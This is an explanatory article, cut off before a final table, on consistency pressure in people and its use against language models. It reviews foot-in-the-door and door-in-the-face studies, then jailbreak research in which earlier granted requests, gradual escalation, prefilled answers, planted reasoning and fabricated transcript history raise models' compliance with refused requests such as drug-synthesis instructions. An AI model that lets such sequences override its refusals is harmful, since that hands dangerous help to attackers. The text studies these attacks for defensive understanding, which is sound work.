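# Self-consistency pressure and the manipulation of reasoning models

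## What consistency pressure is and how it could act on a model

Consistency pressure is any tendency to act in line with what one has, or appears to have, already said, done or reasoned. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1960s, mostly by way of requests: somebody who has just done a stranger a small favour is a little more likely to agree to a bigger one. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise the same question in a new form. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, for example for help in committing a crime. Suppose a model grants such a request more often when the conversation so far shows it agreeing to the act, beginning it or reasoning toward it. Then whoever controls the earlier part of the conversation has a way around the training. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer,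 add one more stretch of earlier text to worry about. (In machine learning, "self-consistency" is also the name of an unrelated method, which samples many answers from a model and keeps the most common one.)

### The foot in the door

The best-known evidence in humans comes from the foot-in-the-door technique of making a small request first so that a larger one is more likely to succeed. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser named the technique in a 1966 paper that reported two field experiments.

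In the first experiment, researchers telephoned 156 women picked at random from the Palo Alto, California, directory. The main request was to let five or six men from a consumers' group into the woman's home for two hours to count and classify her household products. Of the women who heard this request on a first call, 22% agreed. Another group had been called three days earlier and asked to answer some questions about the soaps they used. In that group, 53% agreed.

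Freedman and Fraser ran two more groups, partly to check whether the women in the soap group had agreed simply because they felt they knew the caller. In one, the first call only described the organisation and its survey and asked for nothing; 28% of those women later agreed to the visit. In the other, the caller asked whether the woman would answer questions and, if she agreed, told her that he was just lining up respondents for later; 33% of that group agreed to the visit. Neither rate was significantly above the 22%. Familiarity with the caller therefore accounts for little of the jump, and merely agreeing to answer questions accounts for not much more, so carrying out the small favour seems to be what mattered.

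Textbooks usually retell the second experiment. Experimenters asked some residents either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition for legislation, on the subject of either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different experimenters, who did not know what any resident had been asked before, requested permission to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. Among residents whom nobody had approached before, 4 of 24 (17%) agreed. Among those who had been asked to display the small safe-driving sign, 19 of 25 (76%) agreed. In each of the other three groups, between 47% and 48% agreed.

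That last figure is surprising because a petition about the beauty of California has nothing to do with road safety, and the large request came from a stranger two weeks later. Compliance was still nearly three times the rate in the control group.

The percentages cover everyone the experimenters first approached, including people who refused the small request, as Macmillan Learning noted in *The safe-driving sign study*, a commentary on the original paper. Freedman and Fraser never reported how many people refused it in the sign experiment. In the telephone experiment, about two thirds of the women agreed to the soap questions, and nobody who refused them later let the men in. The 53% of the whole group therefore works out at nearly 80% of the women who had agreed. Comparing this higher figure with the control group's 22% would be a mistake, because it covers only women who tend to say yes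 to callers, while the control group still includes women who would have refused the small request. Experiments on models can go wrong in the same way if the experimenter counts only the conversations in which the model granted the first request.

### How large the effect is

Comparing results like these calls for a common measure. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. The odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another:

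$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

Here $p_1$ is the compliance rate after an earlier request and $p_0$ is the rate for a direct request, meaning the target request with nothing before it. In the sign experiment's strongest group, 19 people agreed and 6 did not, so the odds were 19/6, or about 3.17. In the control group, 4 agreed and 20 did not, so the odds were 0.2. The odds ratio is 3.17/0.2, or about 15.8. A ratio of 1 would mean that the earlier request made no difference. People in the first group were about four and a half times as likely to agree as those in the control group (76% against 17%), not sixteen times. Because the groups were tiny, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide, from about 4 to about 65 by the usual approximation.

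Nobody has since obtained an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984), a meta-analysis of the experiments available by then, put the correlation between the small first request and compliance with the large one at only .17, even under the best conditions. If half of all participants agreed to the large request, that correlation would mean roughly 58% agreeing after a small request against 42% when asked directly, an odds ratio of about 2. The meta-analysis also found that the technique works only for prosocial causes. This makes the finding hard to apply to models, where the request of interest is usually one the model should refuse.

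Direct replications have gone worse still. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. The technique worked in Ukraine in 2003 but failed in Poland that year, and it had no significant effect in either country in 2013. Compliance also dropped between the two dates, which may partly explain the results. Macmillan Learning wondered what woman today would let half a dozen unknown men into her house because of a phone call. If hardly anyone will agree to a request under any conditions, a preliminary favour can't have much measurable effect. The failures could therefore be due more to that particular request than to the technique.

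Experiments that test the same idea with different requests have often succeeded. In one from 2000, Dariusz Dolinski had a young man ask passers-by for directions to a street that did not exist, so they could only say that they did not know. A hundred metres on, a woman asked them to watch her heavy bag for a few minutes, and 58% agreed, compared with 34% of people who had not met the young man. Trying to help him apparently made people more likely to agree, even though they had been unable to help.

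The foot-in-the-door effect can also depend on who makes the second request and when. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied whether the second request came immediately or two days later, and whether it came from the same person or someone new. Compliance was higher than in the control group except when the same person asked again immediately, in which case the technique backfired. This result is in tension with the 1984 meta-analysis, in which the delay made no difference, and with a few successful experiments inside a single conversation. The combination that backfired is also the one most like a chat with a language model, where one user makes one request right after another. The human evidence alone therefore probably doesn't justify expecting a strong foot-in-the-door effect in models.

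### Why it works in people

Freedman and Fraser suggested that a person who grants the small request without being pressured comes to see himself as the kind of person who does such things. Daryl Bem developed this idea fully in self-perception theory. According to Bem, people often learn their own attitudes the way they learn other people's, by observing behavior. An act reveals little about a person if an outside cause, such as a threat or a payment, explains it. Without such a cause, people conclude that they must have wanted to do it.

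The theory predicts that people offered money for a small favor will be less likely to agree to a larger one later than people who help for free, and several experiments support this. In 1979, Miron Zuckerman and two colleagues telephoned people and asked for a five-minute discussion of pedestrian safety, offering half of them $1.50. Two days later, another caller asked for a 25-minute interview on household products. The interview was accepted by 64% of those who had helped for free, 33% of those offered money, and 45% of people who got only the long request. Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, also measured how people saw themselves. Participants who got a dollar for signing a petition on homelessness were less likely to think of themselves as altruistic than those who signed for free, and two days later they were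 less willing to work on a food drive.

Self-perception should also work in reverse, so that one refusal makes the next more likely. Snyder and Cunningham (1975), in *To comply or not comply*, tested this in a field experiment. They asked 30 people to answer 8 survey questions, which almost anyone will do, and 32 others to answer 50, which almost nobody will. They then asked both groups to answer 30 questions. If people infer their character from their actions, the first group should agree more often than people who received no earlier request, and the second group less often. The door-in-the-face technique, in which a requester follows a refused large request with a smaller one, assumes instead that the first refusal makes people more likely to agree to the second request.

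The main rival to self-perception is cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger proposed in 1957. According to this theory, people find it unpleasant to hold two thoughts that clash, and they relieve the discomfort by changing one of them. In the standard experiments, people write essays against their own opinion, and the opinion then shifts. When someone who put up the small sign is asked to put up the big one, refusing would clash with what they did before, and agreeing removes the clash.

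The two theories agree about payment. A dollar gives people both a good outside reason and a good excuse for signing something, so it should weaken both the inference they draw about their own attitudes and the discomfort they feel. The theories differ on whether a conflict is necessary. Few people oppose safe driving, so signing a petition for it rarely contradicts anything the signer already believed. That is a reason to explain the effect of the small favour through self-perception first, and to bring in dissonance, if at all, at the second request.

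Neither theory is well supported. Self-perception predicts that a more effortful first favour should have a larger effect, but Dillard and colleagues found no such relation and judged the theory seriously flawed. In 1995, Donald Gorassini and James Olson measured self-image and compliance in the same people. A small favour made some participants see themselves as more altruistic and made others more likely to comply with a later request, but those whose self-image had changed were no more compliant than the control group. It is also hard to see why a three-inch sign would outweigh the dozens of other requests a person gets in two weeks, many of which they turn down.

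Dolinski answered in 2009 that the inference happens later than Bem's theory suggests. In his account, people grant small favours without thinking. They recall the favour and draw a conclusion about what sort of person they are only when the large request arrives. Robert Cialdini similarly argues that people weighing a hard request remember how they acted before and want to match it. In 1995 Cialdini and two colleagues gave people a questionnaire on how much they value being consistent. Among high scorers, 66% agreed to a 50-item survey after a short one, against 50% of those asked directly. Among low scorers, the figures were 68% and 71%. This looks like good evidence for a consistency motive, although low scorers agreed so often when asked directly that a first request had less room to raise the rate.

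Other psychologists doubt that the first favour changes how people see themselves, and suggest that it changes how they see favours. Robert Rittle had people help a child who was struggling with a vending machine. Afterwards they were less worried that helping a stranger would lead to trouble, but they did not see themselves as much more altruistic. James Cantrill and David Seibold proposed that people compare the second request with the first and so judge it to be about as easy.

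A 2013 French experiment by Nicolas Guéguen and colleagues suggests another explanation. They asked men in the street to take home a 45-question survey on food. Of the men asked directly, 30% accepted. Acceptance rose to 60% among men who first answered eight questions about odd jobs worded to produce "no" answers, and to 83% when the questions were worded to produce "yes" answers. Part of this increase is an ordinary foot-in-the-door effect, since both groups had already answered a short survey. The further rise from 60% to 83% is harder to attribute to commitment, because having once assembled a storage unit doesn't commit anyone to a survey about food. Saying yes several times may make it easier to say yes again. Similar disagreements arise over language models, where experimenters have better means of settling them.

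### How a model comes to read its own words

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. If $x$ is everything that precedes a reply and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the reply, then

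$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each token a model generates depends on all the tokens before it, including those it has just produced. Opening a reply with "Certainly" makes a refusal less likely to follow, because very few paragraphs in ordinary text open that way and then decline.

Developers train reasoning models to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the visible answer. The model then produces the answer from both the request and the reasoning. This is useful because the answer depends on the reasoning. For example, a model that works through sums step by step gets more of them right than one that has to give the total immediately. But the answer still depends on the reasoning when the reasoning is bad.

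A model keeps nothing from one call to the next. A conversation is one long text, with markers that show where the user's turns and the model's turns begin and end. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the whole text again. Some products store notes about their users, but the notes also reach the model as text. So when a model refers to something it said earlier, it relies on the words marked as its own in the transcript.

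Someone else could have written the model's earlier turns. A company that builds a product on top of a model assembles the transcript, and it can shorten, correct or invent the model's side of it. The model has no separate memory to check the transcript against. Given the same text with the same markers, it computes the same probabilities whether it or someone else wrote the earlier turns. The only evidence that someone else wrote them is in the text itself, such as a style or an opinion that the model would rarely produce.

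A model can be consistent only with what the transcript attributes to it, whether or not it really said it. The definition of consistency pressure therefore has to include what one *appears* to have said or done. No experimenter could get a Palo Alto resident to completely accept a false record of her past two weeks, but an experimenter can do the equivalent to a model by editing a file.

This makes some of the human theories fit models better than they fit people. Bem described someone who learns his own attitudes by observing his behaviour. A model reading a transcript is in a similar position, especially if the service removes the reasoning from earlier turns, because the model can then see what it agreed to but not why. In Dolinski's version, people make the inference only when the large request arrives, which is also the only time a model could make it. The puzzle about two weeks of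 other requests disappears too, because the transcript may contain just one earlier request, a few lines up.

### Where the words can come from

Text that appears to be the model's own can enter the context in an earlier turn, in the reasoning, or at the start of the answer. Its position determines how much opportunity the model has to change course.

An earlier turn is complete before the target request arrives. It can be genuine, as in the basic foot-in-the-door technique, where the user asks for something small, the model complies, and the user asks for more. Someone can also fabricate the turn by writing a reply the model never gave and presenting it as part of the conversation history. Either way, the model then starts a new turn, in which it can decline or say that the earlier reply was a mistake.

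A prefill is text that someone else places at the start of the model's answer, from which the model must continue. Prefills have routine, legitimate uses. A programmer who wants a table might supply its first characters so that the model skips the pleasantries. But a prefill leaves the model less room to refuse than a fresh turn would. The answer is already under way, perhaps in the middle of a sentence, so to refuse, the model has to break off and contradict words that seem to be its own.

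Planted reasoning is a prefill placed in the chain of thought. When the model takes over, it appears to have already been thinking and leaning toward some conclusion. Planted reasoning might influence the model less than a prefilled answer would, because the visible answer has not begun and reasoning models often write that they should double-check something and then reverse themselves. It might also influence the model more, because reasoning can supply arguments and the first few words of an answer cannot. Only experiments can show which is true.

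### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

In a harmless case, a traveller asks a model whether to take the coastal or the inland train, and the transcript shows the model recommending the coastal one. The traveller then asks for a final decision. If the model picks the coastal train far more often than it would if the traveller had asked directly, there are at least three possible reasons.

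According to the commitment explanation, the earlier text influences the model because the model treats it as its own act or view. For example, the model keeps recommending the coast because it has already recommended it. This explanation is the closest to what psychologists mean by consistency.

The continuation explanation does not assume that the model has a self. Earlier text influences the model because models produce text that fits what precedes it, whoever wrote it. For example, a passage that praises sea views for three paragraphs tends to conclude in favor of the sea.

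The information explanation is that the earlier text supplies facts or shows what kind of request this is. For example, the earlier reply may have mentioned engineering works on the inland line, or the exchange may read like a chat between railway enthusiasts, who care little about speed. A model does nothing wrong by taking such things into account, but it can still be misled if somebody supplied the facts or the setting dishonestly.

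The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If commitment causes the effect, a developer might train the model to abandon an earlier commitment when it has reason to. If misleading information is the cause, that training would not address it, and the model would need to get better at doubting information in the transcript. The explanations can all be partly true at once, so it is useful to measure how much of an effect disappears when an experimenter changes one feature of the earlier text and leaves the rest alone.

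| Change to the earlier text | If commitment | If continuation | If information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same content, under another author | Effect shrinks | Effect stays, as long as the words stand in the same place | Effect stays, as long as the new author is equally credible |
| A finished sentence in place of an unfinished one | Effect stays | Effect shrinks | Effect stays |
| An unrelated earlier turn in place of a related one | Effect mostly goes | Some of it stays, since a run of obliging replies still sets a pattern | Effect mostly goes |

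In practice, none of these comparisons isolates a single factor as neatly as it appears to in a table. Changing the author of a text usually means moving the text too, because a model distinguishes its own turns from the user's by where the turn markers are. For example, if a half-finished answer is moved from the model's turn to the user's, the model no longer has to continue it. If the effect then disappears, the cause could be either the change of author or the change of position.

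Models learn mostly from human writing, in which a speaker usually stands by what they said earlier. A model that is good at continuing text will therefore keep its own character consistent, as it would a character in a novel, and the author's name would matter even if the model were only continuing text. So a drop in the effect under another author's name shows that the model treats words attributed to it differently, but not that it has anything like the discomfort Festinger had in mind. Probably no experiment on transcripts could show that.

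A smaller flaw in the sentence test is that a grammatically complete sentence can still constrain the next one. A continuation effect should produce a gap between "I recommend the coastal train because" and "I recommend the coastal train.", since only the first forces the next words. But "Here is your itinerary." is also complete, and it leaves little choice about what comes next. A large gap between the two versions is therefore good evidence for continuation, but a small gap is only weak evidence against it.

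Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared related and unrelated earlier turns by testing nine commercial models on 60 requests, each for a negative verdict on one institution of a given class. Every trial of a request was a new conversation that ended with it, and only the part before it varied. That part was empty, a larger version of the same request, a large request on an unrelated topic, or a harmless factual question about the same class of institutions. The model's own reply to the first message stayed in the transcript. This design lets an experimenter separate the effect of the earlier content from the effect of having an earlier turn at all.

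On all nine models, answering the harmless question first *lowered* compliance with the request that followed, by between 3.7 and 34.5 percentage points compared with a direct request. If any yes made the next yes more likely, compliance would have risen. Because the harmless question isn't neutral, the direct request is the safer baseline. Had Jordan measured everything against the conversations with a harmless opening, the qualitative conclusion would have flipped for five of the nine models. Compliance with direct requests also varies widely, from 3.7% to 58.8% of the same 60 requests across the nine models. At 3.7%, compliance can hardly fall further, however strong the influence on the model, so a gap in percentage points can mean quite different things for two models, and the odds ratio is often the fairer comparison.

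## A harmless request before the refused one

The most direct way to test a model for a foot-in-the-door effect is to copy the human experiments by asking for something the model will readily do, and then for something similar that it often refuses. The largest test of this kind was published in *PNAS* in May 2026. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) used 126,000 conversations to test seven persuasion tactics, including making an easier request first, on three reasoning models. These were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three are small, cheap members of their model families, so larger models may behave differently.

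### How the experiment worked

Every conversation ended with a request for instructions for making a regulated substance. The researchers chose the substances from the US federal drug schedules and an official list of regulated chemicals to avoid picking convenient examples. They sorted the candidates by pharmacological category and tested a request for each one on the models without any persuasion. They kept only the candidates for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, and drew one from each of six categories.

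Borderline requests leave compliance room to rise or fall. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study on OpenAI's GPT-4o that often lacked this room. In 12 of 49 combinations of request and tactic, the model complied every time even without the tactic, and in another 10 it never complied. But results from borderline requests may not carry over to requests that a model nearly always refuses.

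The seven tactics come from the work of Robert Cialdini, a co-author of both papers. For each tactic, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt meant to match it in length, tone and context. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, tactic and prompt type, for a total of $3 \times 6 \times 7 \times 2 \times 500 = 126{,}000$ conversations.

Newer models often answer in part instead of refusing or complying outright, so another language model judged each response on a three-level scale. A refusal counted as no compliance, naming the reagents without details such as quantities or temperatures counted as partial compliance, and giving a substantive procedure with such details counted as full compliance. Two people independently rated a sample, which *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports was 70 conversations.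 The correlation with the judge's ratings was about .73, which is decent agreement, although a correlation can be high even if one rater is consistently more lenient. A lenient judge would inflate the compliance rates both with and without persuasion, so it would probably distort the gap between them less than the rates themselves.

Dolan also reported that the models complied "in some capacity" in 35.3% of the control conversations, which implies that the published rates count partial answers as compliance. If so, a compliance rate of 83% doesn't mean that 83% of conversations ended with usable instructions. A tactic that turned refusals into vague answers would score as well as one that turned them into recipes, and a tactic that only got the model to fill in missing quantities wouldn't raise the rate.

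### How much the easier request changed

Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% overall. The rise was largest in the commitment condition, where an easier request came first. The odds ratios below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Tactic | Control | With the tactic | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment (the model first grants an easier request) | 47% | 83% | 5.5 |
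| Unity (the request comes from a relative) | 23% | 45% | 2.7 |
| Social proof (other people commonly ask this) | 57% | 76% | 2.4 |
| Authority (a famous expert asks) | 25% | 35% | 1.6 |
| Liking (the user praises the model) | 19% | 26% | 1.5 |
| Scarcity (time is running out) | 54% | 63% | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity (the user does the model a favour) | 24% | 31% | 1.4 |
| All seven | 35.3% | 51.3% | 1.9 |

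For commitment, the calculation is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{0.83/0.17}{0.47/0.53} \approx 5.5$$

The 1984 meta-analysis of human experiments implies a ratio of about 2 under the best conditions, so the effect is much larger in these models than is usual in people. It also raises the average gain from persuasion, which falls from 16 percentage points to about 12 without the commitment condition.

With 9,000 conversations in each group, the usual approximation gives the ratio a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5.1 to 5.9. That interval is misleadingly narrow, because the conversations in each group are 500 repetitions of each of 18 combinations of model and substance, all following one pattern of prompt. Repeating them gives a precise success rate for these particular conversations, but much less evidence about what would happen if the easier request or the kind of harm were different.

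Averages over three models can also hide large differences between them. An average of 83% could come from three models that each comply about 83% of the time, or from two that always comply and one that complies 49% of the time. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and tactic, significantly in 19, so an easier first request helped at least somewhat on every model. But the effect in a single combination can be far from the average. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reported that for one substance, attributing the request to the user's sister instead of a stranger raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%. The average gain from that tactic was 22 points.

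Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking of the principles, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the prompts. Even among the control prompts, which were all supposed to be neutral, compliance ranged from 19% to 57%, although they concerned the same six substances and went to the same three models. That 38-point spread is slightly larger than the 36 points that the easier request added. The control for commitment was the bare request, and its 47% compliance was higher than that of the *persuasive* prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity. Those prompts set up a scene or added remarks around the request, which apparently made the models less likely to comply.

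### Why the pilot found a larger effect

The main pilot experiment used GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering. The two target requests were to insult the user and to explain how to make a regulated drug. Across 28,000 conversations, the seven tactics raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

GPT-4o mini insulted the user in 18.8% of conversations when asked directly, and in all 1,000 conversations when it had first agreed to a milder insult. An easier first request also raised compliance with the drug request from 0.7% to 100%. The odds ratio of more than 100,000 in the pilot's statistical model is an artefact, because an odds ratio has no finite value when one group never refuses.

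Meincke and colleagues attribute the smaller effect in 2026 to two differences from the pilot, which used a smaller model without reasoning and included an easier request, the insult. The pilot's figures don't support the second explanation. The tactics raised compliance by 39 points for the insult and 38 points for the drug, so leaving out the insult would have made almost no difference to the pilot's effect.

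The gain depended on the request, though. When the researchers tried the same tactics on the same model with three more insults and two more drugs, the average gain was 28 points. The model was probably unusually easy to persuade on the original two requests.

It is also hard to tell how much, if at all, reasoning reduced the effect. GPT-4o is larger than GPT-4o mini, but neither reasons before answering. GPT-4o's compliance rose by only 10 points, from 23% to 33%, even after the researchers left out the cases where it always or never complied. That is a smaller gain than the reasoning models showed in 2026, although the requests and prompts were different. Measuring the contribution of reasoning would require running the same model with reasoning on and off, and the 2026 experiment only ran the models with it on. Its results do show that reasoning isn't enough to protect a model.

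The newer models also sometimes detected the persuasion. In one case, a model's reasoning included a remark that the user was trying to butter it up. Two of the researchers, Lennart Meincke and Dan Shapiro, told Dolan that compliance plummets when a newer model detects a tactic, so they had to use subtler versions. The 16 points therefore reflect persuasion adapted to these models, and a cruder attempt would probably achieve less. An easier first request needs little disguise because the exchange looks like two ordinary questions in a row, which may be partly why it still worked so well.

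The effect of the commitment condition shrank partly because the baseline was higher. In the pilot, models granted an average of about 10% of requests made without a tactic, and making an easier request first raised that to 100%. In 2026, the models already granted 47% without a tactic, so the most any tactic could add was 53 points. Making an easier request first added 36 points, about two thirds of the possible gain.

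### Commitment or context

Meincke and colleagues suggest that models follow through on commitments because people constantly do so in the human writing that models learn from, and that training on human feedback strengthens the habit. They consider this the most plausible explanation but say they don't know exactly why persuasion works. Their experiment can't establish this explanation, because the commitment condition differs from its control in other ways besides commitment.

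For most of the other tactics, the persuasive prompt and the control differ by a few words. For commitment, the control is the target request alone, while in the persuasive version the user first asks for a related procedure and the model provides it. This earlier exchange makes chemistry the topic, suggests that the user is working through a series of similar questions, provides a worked example, and sets a pattern of question and full answer that the next question fits. Any of these could raise compliance even in a model with no tendency to act consistently with its earlier responses.

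The reciprocity condition provides an accidental check on the worked example. In this condition, the *user* supplies the instructions for an easier substance as a favour and then makes the target request. In the published sample conversations, the easier substance is the same as in the commitment condition, so both transcripts contain a procedure for it. Compliance was 83% when the model had written the procedure, but only 24% or 31% when the user had supplied it, depending on how much trouble the user claimed to have taken. Both lower figures are well below the 47% when the user made only the target request.

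Chemical information alone therefore probably can't explain the effect of the easier request. But the comparison doesn't show that commitment explains it, because moving the procedure to the user's turn also breaks the pattern of question and answer. A user who arrives with one set of instructions and asks for another may also look more suspicious than someone who is merely curious. Even if an earlier answer contains no useful chemistry, the model may treat having given it as evidence that questions of this type are acceptable in the conversation.

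Comparing the pilot's control group for scarcity with its direct condition also shows what happens after a general promise to help, although nobody designed the control to test commitment. In the control group, the user first asked for help with an unspecified task, adding that there was no hurry, and the model replied that it would of course help. The user then made the target request in the same words as in the direct condition.

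| What came before the target request | Insult | Drug instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.8% | 0.7% |
| The model promised to help with an unspecified task | 13.2% | 47.9% |
| The model granted an easier request of the same kind | 100% | 100% |

The promise made the insult slightly less likely but raised compliance with the drug request from 0.7% to 47.9%. If models simply tried to keep their word, it should have made both requests more successful, since "of course" is about as explicit as a commitment gets. A related favour worked every time for both. The first exchange therefore apparently has to resemble the second request to have a reliable effect, which fits the commitment and information explanations better than the continuation explanation, in which any obliging reply leads to another. But the promise had nothing to do with chemistry, so its large effect on the drug request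 makes the continuation explanation hard to rule out.

The similarity between the two requests also makes the experiment less like the human ones. Freedman and Fraser first asked people a few questions about soap, then asked for a two-hour search of the house. GPT-4o mini was asked for one insult and then a slightly ruder one, and the reasoning models were asked for one synthesis and then another in the same family. A model could reasonably treat the first insult as evidence that the user was joking and that the second would be equally harmless. That would be closer to Cantrill and Seibold's suggestion, that people judge the second request by comparing it with the first, than to a change in self-perception.

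Another difference from the human evidence is that an immediate second request from the same person raised compliance sharply here, but backfired in the experiment by Chartrand and colleagues. People may resent being asked again so soon, or feel that they have already done their share, while a model has much less reason to. However, answering a harmless request first lowered compliance in all nine models that Jordan tested.

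### Gradual escalation

Other researchers have tried many small steps instead of one. The idea dates back to at least 2024, when Wang, Xie and colleagues built an automated attack that approaches a harmful question through a series of milder ones (*Foot In The Door*). They tested it with 60 harmful questions on eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. On average, the models answered 83.9% of the harmful questions under the attack (the attack success rate). When asked directly, they answered between 0% and 15%, depending on the model.

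Wang and colleagues explain this through self-perception theory, but they didn't test that explanation against any other. The escalating attack also had several chances to succeed, compared with one for the direct request, and it changed the framing of the final question as well as what came before it. The extra chances probably don't explain the whole difference, because two rival automated attacks, each with 20 rounds of revision, never succeeded on either of the two Claude models, while escalation succeeded 68.3% and 83.3% of the time. The change of framing is harder to rule out, because it would make a difference even without the earlier turns.

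A year later, *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger version of the attack on seven models, none of them a reasoning model. Its average success rate was 94% on one standard set of harmful requests and 91% on another, compared with 59% and 55% for the best earlier multi-turn attack in the comparison. The paper gives the success rates against GPT-4o as 88% and 84% in one place and 93% and 90% in another. The overall averages are consistent with the lower pair.

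The ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes, are more useful than these headline rates. In one, Weng and colleagues shortened the conversation. The attack remained effective when they dropped the early, mild turns and kept the later ones, but it did much worse when they kept the mild turns and then jumped straight to the final request.

This makes it hard to call the result a foot-in-the-door effect. In the human technique, the small favour at the start makes people more likely to agree to the large request, which can come two weeks later with nothing in between. Here the harmless beginning was largely dispensable, and the turns that mattered were the ones that already resembled the target. In a separate measurement, the average harmfulness of the models' answers rose from 2.32 at the first step to 4.23 at the last, on a scale from 1 to 5. Near the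 end, the transcript already contains answers almost as harmful as the one the attacker wants, which may explain why those turns mattered. A model would give the final answer whether it was merely continuing the pattern or was under pressure to stay consistent with its earlier answers.

The full method adds other components to escalation, including one that gets the model to revise an earlier answer that was too cautious for the attacker's purposes. When Weng and colleagues removed all the additional components, the success rate fell from 98% to 59% on Meta's LLaMA-3 and from 92% to 75% on its successor, LLaMA-3.1. On two versions of Alibaba's Qwen it fell to 76% and 80%. Plain escalation therefore accounts for most of the success on these models, though the other components contribute substantially on LLaMA-3. Removing only the revision component cut the rate on LLaMA-3 to 79% and left the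 rate on LLaMA-3.1 unchanged. Revising an answer may deepen the model's commitment to it, but it also puts more harmful text into the transcript, so this ablation can't show whether the model is staying consistent with its earlier answers or just continuing the text in front of it.

Part of the attack's success may have nothing to do with the target model's earlier answers. Weng and colleagues also tested the attack against separate filters that screen conversations for harmful content. These filters had no earlier answers to stay consistent with, yet the attack still succeeded 78% to 84% of the time with the best of them in place. The filters may be weak, or a request made in small steps may look less harmful to any reader, even one who hasn't agreed to the earlier steps.

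Weng and colleagues also tested whether the attack works when the model did not write the earlier answers itself. They attacked one model, then gave the resulting conversations to other models as their own history. Conversations from LLaMA-3.1 succeeded on 76% of requests with a Mistral model, 74% with a Qwen model and 70% with GPT-4o mini. Conversations from GPT-4o mini succeeded on 85% with the Mistral model and 64% with a second Qwen model. Attacking these four models directly succeeded on 94% to 96% of requests.

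Borrowed answers thus had most of the effect of genuine ones, and the remaining gap may have nothing to do with authorship, since a direct attack adapts to the model's replies while a borrowed conversation is fixed in advance. The result is still weaker evidence against the commitment explanation than it may seem, because the borrowed answers appeared in the model's own turns and weren't presented as another model's.

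## A refused request before a smaller one

When a model grants a small request and then a larger one, consistency pressure is hard to distinguish from being easy to persuade, because either would lead the model to agree. A better test is to make a large request that the model refuses, then ask for a smaller version of the same thing. If the model keeps to what it did before, the first refusal should make it more likely to refuse again. In people, refusing the large request tends to make them more likely to grant the smaller one, which is what the door-in-the-face technique relies on.

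### The door in the face

Cialdini and colleagues introduced the technique in 1975. They asked students to take a group of boys from a juvenile detention centre on a two-hour trip to the zoo. Of the students who heard only this request, 16.7% agreed. The researchers first asked other students to volunteer at the centre for two hours a week for two years. After refusing, 50.0% of these students agreed to the zoo trip, an odds ratio of 5.

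The result has held up better than the original foot-in-the-door experiment. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the 1975 study in Germany and found similar compliance rates. They approached 410 people, compared with 72 in 1975, according to *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, the lead author's article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. One comparison group heard another small request first instead of a large one. These people agreed less often than those who had refused the large request, so being asked twice doesn't by itself account for the effect.

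The average effect across many experiments is small, though. Thomas Feeley's *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) put the correlation at .14 when researchers counted who said yes, and at .08 when they counted who followed through. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984) found a correlation of .15, close to its figure for the foot in the door, but only when the second request came soon after the first. The same person also has to make both requests, preferably face to face and for a good cause. A chat with a model meets the conditions of timing and a single requester, but it usually isn't face to face or for a good cause.

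Psychologists disagree about why the technique works. Cialdini proposed that people feel they should return the requester's concession with one of their own. Others think that the small request looks smaller next to the large one, or that people feel guilty about refusing. Terrier, Joule and Marfaing (2011), in *Requester's Acceptance and Non-Acceptance of the Refusal of the Initial Request*, asked 168 students in France to help a charity on one Saturday. Of those asked directly, 28.6% agreed, compared with 52.4% of those who had first refused to help every weekend for a year. But when the recruiter said while making the large request that he understood some people couldn't accept, only 31.0% agreed to the small one. When he said instead that he found a refusal hard to understand, 73.8% agreed.

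The two requests were the same size in all these groups, so a contrast in size can't explain why the recruiter's remark mattered so much. People seem to agree partly to relieve their discomfort about having refused. A model trained on human writing might imitate this, but nothing about how it produces text guarantees that it will.

### The technique on nine models

Jordan tried the full sequence on models, with the model itself refusing the larger request. Each of the 60 target requests asked for a single opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has known about for years. The larger version of that request asked the model to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct, and add that anyone who disagreed was a fool or brainwashed. The target request included none of these three demands.

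Each model received each target request ten times in each of four conditions: with no earlier turn, after the larger version, after a harmless question, and after an unrelated large request. This made 600 conversations per model and condition. Two judge models from companies other than the tested model's rated the final reply without seeing the earlier turns, and a reply counted as compliance only if both judges rated it as compliant. An author also labelled 100 replies by hand and, where the two judges agreed with each other, gave the same rating as they did 91% of the time.

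The odds ratios in this table compare the refused larger request with the direct request, and are calculated from the published percentages.

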